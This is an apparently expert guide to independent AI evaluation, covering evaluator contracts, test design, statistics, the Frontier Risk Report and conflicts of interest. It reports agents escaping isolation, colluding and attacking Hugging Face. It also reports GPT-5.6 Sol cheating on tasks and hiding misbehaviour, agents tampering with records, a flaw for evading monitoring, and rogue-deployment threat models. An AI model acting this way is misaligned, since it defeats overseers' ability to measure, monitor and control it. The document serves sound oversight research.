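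METR's joint report on four companies contains a good model for a disclosure statement. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. An evaluator should secure the right to make such a statement before seeing the evidence, because the developer will be less willing to grant it once the developer has something to hide.

In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also said that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these included its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore knew they couldn't fully check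 the argument, but they couldn't see whether a bottleneck might soon slow the research down.

It is unclear how the redaction categories apply to such a case. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture among them, and research bottlenecks don't clearly fit any of these. The categories may be broader than that list, or earlier terms may have covered this work, which METR had been doing for months. A founder should ask to see all the categories in writing and test them on a hypothetical finding before signing.

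A dispute clause should specify who decides and how quickly. If the developer's own manager has the final say, the evaluator can only complain. An independent expert bound by confidentiality could decide whether a sentence contains a trade secret. Without such an expert, the evaluator should be able to disclose that a dispute remains and how it affects the conclusions.

Developers may also ask for a *cooling-off period*, during which the evaluator's staff can't work on a rival's models. Reuters' report in The Indian Express mentions talks about a weaker version, which would stop evaluators from being embedded at two labs at once. Such a rule can protect secrets, but it prevents an evaluator from noticing that two companies have the same problem. A cooling-off period also leaves fewer staff available to work with other developers. If six people spend four months at one developer and then avoid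 its rivals for six more, they do 24 person-months of work but are unavailable to other developers for up to 60. Any restriction should apply to the individuals who saw the secrets. A ban on the whole organisation would have prevented METR from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Trade secrets, approved interviews and three dismissals

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take a job at a competitor or mention a detail to a friend there. Anthropic also says some safety information could help malicious actors, and the evaluators themselves are targets for hackers. But a company's most valuable secrets may also be the best evidence about risk. For example, a new training method might explain both why a model is capable and why it gives deceptive answers.

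OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio). Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list of interviewees.

Critics think these arrangements let a company hide its problems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter someone who wants to report something about a manager.

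The critics have the stronger argument, at least on interviews. Anthropic had agreed to broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI had a precedent even if the industry had no standard. Anthropic also showed one way to protect secrets, by excluding a few categories and letting employees talk about the rest. Still, the agreement was only weeks old and covered one evaluator that Anthropic knew well, so it doesn't prove that a company can safely give several organisations the same access.

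Three of the critics are researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, including Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says he saw outside auditors in his last week negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing can't achieve its purpose if a company just hires auditors for one task and doesn't give them an employee's access. According to CNBC, OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni and Korbak attribute their dismissal to how they communicated with outside evaluators.

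Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether OpenAI's dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees may now be afraid to answer an evaluator's questions. The contract should therefore state that an employee who honestly answers a question within the agreed scope hasn't broken the developer's confidentiality rules. The developer should tell its staff this in writing before the first interview. The clause would also help the developer, because employees would know which subjects they still can't discuss.

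### Which terms to refuse

An evaluator should refuse an agreement that lets the developer change the evaluator's conclusions or advertise the assessment while the evaluator has to stay silent. It should also insist on the right to disclose who chose the scope and what access the developer refused. Without that information, readers may mistake a review of a few selected documents for an examination of the company.

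Secret redactions are nearly as bad. METR and Redwood accepted them in the monitoring exercise, which was defensible because the main purpose was to find vulnerabilities that OpenAI could fix. They found several, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. An evaluator could accept the same terms for work it describes as advice, but shouldn't for a report meant to tell the public whether a model is safe.

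The argument for accepting a poor first agreement is that the terms may improve once the developer knows the evaluator. An unknown evaluator that refuses every imperfect offer may never get the chance to show that it can keep information confidential. METR had no right to publish what it found about GPT-4, and Anthropic still held a veto when METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report. In May 2026 METR published its verdict that another part of Anthropic's risk reporting did not adequately support its conclusion, and by October Anthropic no longer held the veto. SecureBio's terms may also improve, since Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review.

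However, METR's progress isn't clear evidence that patience works. Its best agreement came after the Hugging Face attack and the public promises of September, when Anthropic had much more to gain from a credible evaluator. Even when a developer has no veto, an evaluator's wish to be invited back can influence its report. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and were admirably open about a pressure that few evaluators would admit.

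A poor first agreement is therefore most acceptable when it is short, the evaluator can publish its terms, and the organisation could survive without a second one. Before the work starts, the evaluator should send the developer a written list of the terms that have to improve next time. Insisting on them will be harder once the evaluator's staff work in the developer's offices and the evaluator risks losing a follow-up project.

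## Running an assessment from scope to report

Even with a signed contract and a team in place, an evaluator may have only a few weeks with the model. The work usually goes in this order: state the claim, choose evidence that could refute it, run a pilot, elicit the model's best performance, do the full run, read the transcripts, check anything odd, let the developer correct factual errors, write down the assessment's limits, and publish.

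*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), gives advice on the testing steps. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or the special problems of testing agents, though many of its practices apply to agents too. ISED covers what to disclose after testing.

### Stating a claim and trying to refute it

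Suppose a developer will add safeguards if its new model is good enough at breaking into company networks. The evaluator might test the claim that, with a specified set of tools and 50 million tokens per task, the model solves fewer than 40% of network-attack tasks that take a professional four to eight hours. The most common mistake at this step is starting with a topic, such as "cyber risk", instead of a claim. A sign of this mistake is that two team members give different answers when asked separately which result would make the claim false.

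METR tested a claim of this kind for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It had previously found that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks, so it checked whether the new model was a small improvement. An unexpected change in the model's architecture or training incentives, or a time horizon far above the trend, could have refuted that. METR found no such changes and estimated the time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, which was on trend.

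When choosing evidence, teams often pick tests whose results they can already predict. A test has this problem if nobody can name a plausible score that would change the conclusion. For example, if every task is far too hard, the model will score zero whether or not the claim is true. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking. A low score in one area therefore can't support a claim about all of them.

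Evidence that could refute a claim about a model's motives is harder to find. METR (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is sensible, but it means a low count of detected incidents can't show that a model behaves well, because the model may be hiding its misbehaviour. The evaluator needs separate evidence of how much the developer's monitoring misses, which METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't supply.

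To meet tight deadlines, the UK institute at first tested in tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If a result was worrying or surprising, the institute spent another one or two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, possibly followed by several weeks of deeper work. This saves a lot of effort, but a model that wrongly looks harmless in the automated tests never reaches the better ones. The institute called this an open question. One partial remedy would be to pick a few unremarkable results at random and send them to the next tier too.

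### The pilot and elicitation

A pilot is a small run that shows whether the test works. Pilots usually fail by missing broken tasks. A common sign of a broken task is that no model or person solves it. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If 35% of tasks are impossible, a model that scores 52% has solved 80% of the solvable tasks. Agents are also more likely to cheat when a task is impossible, and most of the agents that looked for a way around the ExploitGym scorer had an impossible task.

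The pilot should also check that the evaluator is testing the intended model. A company that hosts a model may limit how much text it can handle or compress it to save money, and software that formats prompts incorrectly can also weaken it. NAAIMES recommends comparing the pilot's results with scores published by the developer or others. A large unexplained gap is a sign that something is wrong.

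The team should use different tasks for elicitation and for the final score. Otherwise it will tune the prompts to the particular tasks, which NAAIMES calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guide suggests 2–5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. If the score is much higher on the tuning tasks than on the final ones, the team has probably overfitted. If the score was still rising after the last change, or if many answers are refusals, the team has probably stopped tuning too soon.

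A team comparing several models has to grade them all the same way, even if the claim requires the team to use the best prompt it can find for each model.

### How much forty tasks can show

Suppose the evaluator has 200 network-attack tasks and keeps 20% of them, or 40, for the final test. The model solves 12 of the 40, or 30%. This is below the 40% threshold, but the model might have reached the threshold on another 40 tasks of the same kind.

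The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty, gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with the observed one. A rate *p* is inside the 95% interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* tasks. If the model's true rate were 18%, the standard error on 40 tasks would be about 6 percentage points, so a score of 30% would be about two standard errors too high. If the true rate were 45%, the standard error would be about 8 points, and 30% would be almost two standard errors too low. The interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model is above the threshold.

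With 160 tasks and the same success rate, the interval narrows to about 23% to 38%, and the claim holds. (Four times as many tasks make the interval only about half as wide.) Keeping 20% of tasks for the final test would then require 800 tasks in total. But NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so the evaluator could explore and tune on 40 of its 200 tasks and keep 160 for the final test. The evaluator might elicit slightly less from the model this way, but that seems worth accepting when the score may be close to the threshold.

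Measuring rare failures takes many more runs. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without leaving its permitted area. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The true rate could therefore still be near 1%, and a developer that then used the agent a million times could see 10,000 failures. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

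These calculations assume that runs are independent, which is often untrue of agents. A team usually runs each task several times, and a model that lacks the necessary knowledge on the first attempt will probably lack it on the tenth. Runs also share a harness and scoring code, so one bug can affect all of them. Agents may also affect each other directly. OpenAI meant to isolate its ExploitGym agents, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and share their work.

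Suppose the 300 clean runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If all the attempts at a task ended the same way, the evaluator would have only 30 independent observations, and the true failure rate could be almost 10%. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, a standard correction would divide the 300 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, leaving the equivalent of about 55 independent runs and an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate. This problem shows up when the model passes some tasks every time and never passes others. The team should then base its interval on the number of tasks and spend any remaining budget on new situations instead of more repeats.

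### The full run and the transcripts

Before the full run, the team should fix the prompts, tools, budget and scoring rules. It needs to keep everything the model received and produced, any AI grader's reasoning, and the exact versions of the model and the code. NAAIMES also recommends labelling each run as debugging, tuning or final. Without labels, a debugging run can easily end up in the results. One sign of this is a mismatch between the number of runs planned and the number analysed.

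Someone then has to read transcripts, starting with failures and anything unusual. A run might fail because the model couldn't do the task, but also because it misread the instructions, gave the right answer in the wrong format or refused without saying so. Successful runs need reading too, because some may involve cheating. If the team can state the success rate but can't describe how the model usually fails, it hasn't read enough. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down, so the team shouldn't treat a transcript that doesn't mention testing as evidence that the model thought the situation was real.

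Some results will look wrong, such as a model solving the longest task in four minutes or scoring well below its predecessor. The usual mistake is to investigate only the unwelcome ones. A team that expects a weak model will look for cheating behind every high score and won't check whether a broken tool caused the low ones. A sign of this bias is that nearly all the corrections move the score in the same direction. It helps to decide before the run which results to check, such as any success in less than a tenth of the usual time and any task on which every attempt fails.

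### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A team that finds cheating still has to decide how to count it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon from the same set of runs.

| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
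|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A journalist could write "OpenAI's new model lags behind its rival" or "OpenAI's new model can do seven weeks' work", depending on which estimate METR had reported first.

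The choice matters so much because METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, a few long tasks determine where it crosses. Suppose the model solves two of ten such tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the team leaves those runs out. So these tasks could be beyond the model's horizon, within it or exactly at it.

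Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do, unless the claim is about its ability to find exploits. Leaving out the runs where it cheated can also overstate its ability, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it can't otherwise solve, which leaves an easier set. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as failure still seems the best default for a claim about how much work a model can do properly. For a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the team should check whether the claim still holds when the cheating runs are left out or counted as successes.

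METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, because the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared suggested the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of existing models. METR was right to make clear that its conclusion depended partly on the developer's own evidence.

Besides cheating, a shortage of hard tasks can make an estimate uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

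It is also unclear how far any of these numbers apply to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself has listed: software can score every task automatically, the tasks involve no other agents, and few of them limit resources or punish mistakes. He argues that the results are therefore almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes a little too far, because a model that fails at tidy tasks will probably fail at messy ones too. But high scores need more caution, since success at tidy tasks is much weaker evidence of success at messy ones.

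An evaluator should choose its scoring rule before the run and also publish the results under the other reasonable rules. Readers can tell that the rule was chosen afterwards if the report gives a justification for it that isn't in the plan. If the rules lead to different conclusions, the report's main finding should be that the test couldn't measure the model reliably.

### Corrections, limits and publication

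The developer should see a draft, since it may notice that the evaluator has misread a log or named the wrong version of a model. This review usually goes wrong when the developer moves from correcting facts to negotiating, for example by asking for softer wording without offering new evidence. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that, after feedback from OpenAI, they made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack. Readers can't tell which edits changed the emphasis. An evaluator could record every change the developer requests, along with the evidence for it and the decision, and publish at least how many it accepted.

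A section on limits often fails because it is generic. It should explain how the assessment's conclusion might be wrong. For example, "We had 40 tasks, so the true success rate could be above the threshold" is more useful than "AI evaluation is an evolving science", which could appear in any report. The section should also report disagreement within the team, as METR did in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

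When publishing, the evaluator has to give readers enough detail to judge the test without helping attackers or making the questions unusable in future tests. The table applies ISED's guidance to the network-attack example.

| Part of the report | Publish | Withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim, the decision it informs and the kind of attacker the test represents | Nothing |
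| Method | How the team calculated scores, the AI grader's version and instructions, and how many grades people checked | Prompts and techniques that would help an attacker |
| Tasks | Their number, subjects, languages and date, how the team checked them, and harmless invented examples | Dangerous content, and most of the remaining tasks |
| Model | Version, settings, tools and token budget | Details that the contract protects |
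| Results | Intervals, known errors and other models' scores | Transcripts that contain working attacks |
| Interests | The evaluator's relationship with the developer, including payments and free credits | Nothing |

Evaluators can send the details of a successful attack on the safeguards to the developer or a government institute through a secure channel. The number of attempts per task is easy to leave out of the method section. Some evaluators count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would then score about 83% with five attempts per task, so a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't interpret the score.

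An evaluator can withhold too much detail from a report, or too little. Before publishing, it could give the draft to two trusted outsiders, one of them an expert in attacks. The report needs more detail if the other reader can't explain how the test worked, and less if the expert can reconstruct an attack from it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR applied a similar process to companies instead of a single model. The report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR asked whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a deployment could withstand the company's attempts to find it or shut it down.

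Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their confidential facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval, and made minor edits in response.

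METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. This structure suits a claim about risk, because strong evidence against any one of the three would refute the claim.

METR assessed means by looking at what the agents could do. In one test, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and agents could complete versions that would take people weeks. To assess motive, METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations and tests of how agents tend to behave. It relied more on real incidents and on agents' cheating in METR's own tasks, and rated incidents by how far the agent had overstepped its limits and how deceptive it had been. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which one had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity,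 METR found that the best models still needed written reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors can probably detect bad intentions by reading that reasoning. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected the second conclusion to weaken substantially within months.

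The report is unusually open about its gaps. Any company could have left the pilot without METR telling the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and the companies removed a number of interesting details that didn't meet that standard. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell whose monitoring was weakest.

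METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. That is a reasonable test, but an evaluator that applied it only to unflattering claims would produce a report that favoured the companies. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected such decisions and said it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The report's overall conclusion is probably more reliable than the impression it gives of any one company.

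### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face came four months after the period that the *Frontier Risk Report* covered. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal what they did.

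The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised. About 63,000 of the board's items were ordinary messages, and reading each one for ten seconds would take 175 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total. Reading a single transcript of a million tokens at 20,000 tokens an hour would take another 50 hours, and many transcripts were several times longer.

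So Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The work used roughly $400,000 of free credits, more than a year's compute in the invented budget for twelve people. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A small evaluator couldn't have done this work without the developer's help, even with the right staff.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Greenblatt later wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. The investigators were also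 relying on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the evidence even though it had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

They checked whether the data were complete by looking for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly sampled messages. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. By the shortcut above, even 100 matches out of 100 would allow a true gap of about 3%. Because parts of some transcripts were missing, they estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

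The findings don't all depend on the AI analysis to the same degree:

| Finding | Main evidence | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate communicated and attacked Hugging Face | Stored messages, transcripts and the companies' own accounts | Very well |
| About 1,200 agents used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files | Searches and counts of stored data | Well, as approximate numbers |
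| About 700 joined the attack | Partly AI classification | Well enough to show that it was hundreds, not dozens |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked | The agents' messages and written reasoning, much of which AI selected | Fairly well for the group, less so for any one agent |
| A given share of agents showed a certain attitude | AI classification | Poorly |
| Stories about individual agents | AI summaries | Poorly, unless a person checked the transcript |

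OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the basic facts of the attack. This confirmation is not fully independent because the outside investigation partly informed OpenAI's own, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before either investigation began. The figures for the agents' attitudes are much weaker. An AI classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their own records, while earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%.

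Mother Jones rightly called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. But according to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that narrower initial investigations could establish basic facts quickly. This one did so within a month. It provides good evidence of what happened, but only weak evidence of why OpenAI's models were inclined to do it.

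A team with a similar job should start by asking how the developer selected the data. Wijk and colleagues couldn't repeat some of their early experiments, which used only about 285 transcripts, once the fuller set arrived. Someone on the team who doesn't run the AI analysis should also check a random sample of its claims against the original transcripts. If that person checked 60 claims and found three errors, the report could state an error rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 14%. At an hour per claim, the checks would take 60 hours, a third of what three people can work in six days, so the evaluator should probably send a fourth person.

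## Showing that the evaluator is competent and impartial

Readers of an evaluation report need to know both that the evaluators could have found a serious problem and that they would have reported it. Virologists who own shares in the developer may notice that a model helps with biological weapons but understate the finding. A charity with no ties to the company may miss the problem because nobody on its staff knows which laboratory steps are hard.

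METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives readers some evidence of METR's competence and impartiality. METR learned that one of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had never directly answered the key question, and it published this even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR also disclosed that it hadn't deeply investigated Anthropic's assumption that models would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and hacking.

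### What a staff conflict policy should cover

The people who carry out an assessment have interests of their own, whoever pays the organisation. A written conflict-of-interest policy should cover everyone who can change the report, including the directors and the editor.

Owning shares in a developer is the clearest conflict of interest for an assessor. If an assessor owns $500,000 of shares and a harsh report would reduce their value by 10%, publishing it would cost the assessor $50,000. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. They allow other auditors to hold shares because so many AI experts own them that a full ban might leave too few auditors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is stricter. Anyone Apollo considers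 to have a financial interest in a developer takes no part in evaluating it.

Apollo's rule seems better for a small team, where a junior engineer may be the only person who reads a transcript. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so a founder should ask candidates about them before making a job offer. The policy should also cover shares in the developer's rivals, since an evaluator who owns them might gain from a report that is too harsh.

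Developers' own staff face the same problem. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argued that someone hired to evaluate Claude's character should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by finding it unsafe. The commenter also thought such people should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies, but accepted that this is difficult when AI makes up so much of the market.

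When a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent former employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. The promise of a future job at a developer is harder to deal with because both sides may keep it quiet. An evaluator could require staff to report their first serious conversation about a job with a developer, and then take them off any assessment of that developer.

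Staff should also declare a partner, close relative or housemate who works for a developer. Friendship is harder to define, and in a small field many assessors will have friends at the labs. One workable test is whether the assessor would hesitate to publish a finding that might lead to the friend losing their job. If so, a colleague should assess that friend's team.

Staff could accept gifts worth up to perhaps $50 a year from any one developer and log everything they accept. This would allow a sandwich during a day of interviews, but not gifts worth real money, such as flights to a conference or free credits for a personal project. A fixed limit would also save staff from judging each offer.

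Even unpaid consulting creates a conflict of interest, because a person who helped design a safeguard won't want to find that it fails. That person shouldn't assess it later. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, publishes its consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*. It works for companies that build frontier models and charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that a charity doesn't subsidise them. It also publishes its tax filings, which let outsiders check some of what it says about its finances.

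### What METR, Apollo and Transluce disclose

METR aims to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to use each assessment's report to disclose any that remain. Disclosure helps readers, but they still can't tell how much a conflict influenced the report. Removing the conflicted person from the work, as Apollo does, gives better protection if someone else on the team can do it.

Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee for its evaluations, while METR takes no money from AI companies. To limit the conflict of interest, Apollo refuses fees that depend on its findings, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It published these rules in November 2025, two months before it announced that it would become a company and sell monitoring software. A software sale is neither a grant nor an investment, so the rules as worded wouldn't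 stop a developer from becoming a major customer. The published rules also don't mention job offers, friendships or gifts, though Apollo describes only part of its internal policy.

Brundage and colleagues explain that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Transluce will follow AEF-1 in its report on its unpaid pilot at OpenAI, so readers will learn about the organisation's ties to OpenAI but not necessarily about each assessor's. An evaluator could publish its full policy on staff conflicts of interest, since nothing in it needs to be secret, and state in each report how many people recused themselves.

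### Evaluators, developers and funders who know each other

A conflict policy works best when conflicts are rare, but in AI safety many of the people who assess developers, work for them or fund evaluators already know each other. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and at least one member of Apollo's evaluation team later went there. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* says that Transluce's staff include former Google DeepMind research scientists and that it regularly competes with the top labs for talent. Evaluators also recruit from one another. Ryan Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face attack while at Redwood Research, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. Agreement between two evaluators is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their staff had never worked together.

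Funders also have personal ties within the field. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported Apollo. It acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Evaluators' staff also help write the standards their organisations might have to meet. Of the 48 people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes such standards, 11 worked at AVERI, METR, Apollo or Transluce.

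Close ties to lab staff do give evaluators access. An Anthropic employee initiated METR's three-week attack on the company's monitoring, separately from METR's formal risk assessment. An evaluator without such ties might have waited months for the legal department to reply. Coefficient Giving likewise considers its staff's connections a useful source of context and information. People who have worked together can also often discuss a problem they only half understand before anyone has to write a formal answer.

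There is also good evidence that closeness softens judgement. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships affected its assessment of four companies, and gave this as its reason for offering them a silent exit and setting "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

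METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's central arguments despite their close ties, so such ties don't always silence an evaluator. But readers can't see the criticisms that an evaluator decided not to make. A better test would give the same evidence to a team with close ties to the lab and a team without them, then compare their reports. Without such a test, we don't know how much close ties affect what evaluators report.

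Close ties may distort the choice of what to investigate more than the reporting of facts. Assessors who attended the same training programmes and rely on the same donors may all worry about models escaping human control. Without any pressure from a developer, they could agree that a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers is somebody else's job. Disclosure wouldn't help much, since everyone would disclose the same ties. An evaluator could instead recruit a financial auditor or an aviation inspector and give that person a say over the scope and the summary. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes a related point about skills. The community that knows how to gather evidence and stand behind a written opinion can't do the whole job alone, and neither can the community that knows how AI systems fail.

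### What the four assurance levels require

Good assessors can still miss a problem if they have only three weeks and the public version of a model. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) link the confidence an audit deserves to its length, access and methods. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it could detect | What it could miss |
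|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, its chains of thought and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; documents that don't match practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, full safety cases, interviews across departments | Careless practice; selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
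| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff, systems and decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspection of hardware and unannounced visits, as well as everything above | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

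At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one people use. At AAL-3, more than one auditor takes part, and they may examine anything in the company. AAL-4 is meant for cases where even a hostile reader has to accept the result, such as an agreement between the US and China on AI safety.

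The levels are also meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled while its engineers use a more capable internal model with far broader permissions. Or the auditor might test a model on Monday, and the company might give it a new tool on Thursday that makes an old weakness dangerous. The auditor's findings would be accurate in both cases, but they would mislead a reader who applied them to the whole company.

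Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026 with enough investment. Assessments in late 2026 met parts of that standard, since METR's access at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI were much deeper than AAL-1 requires. But Apollo's four claims all concern subversion and METR's work at Anthropic mostly concerns loss of control, while a full audit would also cover misuse, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. These assessments may therefore justify AAL-2 confidence in particular claims, but not in the company as a whole.

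A financially independent evaluator may still not have seen enough to assess a company in depth. Brundage and colleagues would require the money for an AAL-3 audit to come from someone other than the company being audited. METR already meets that condition, yet its assessment of four companies lasted about a month and relied heavily on what the companies chose to share.

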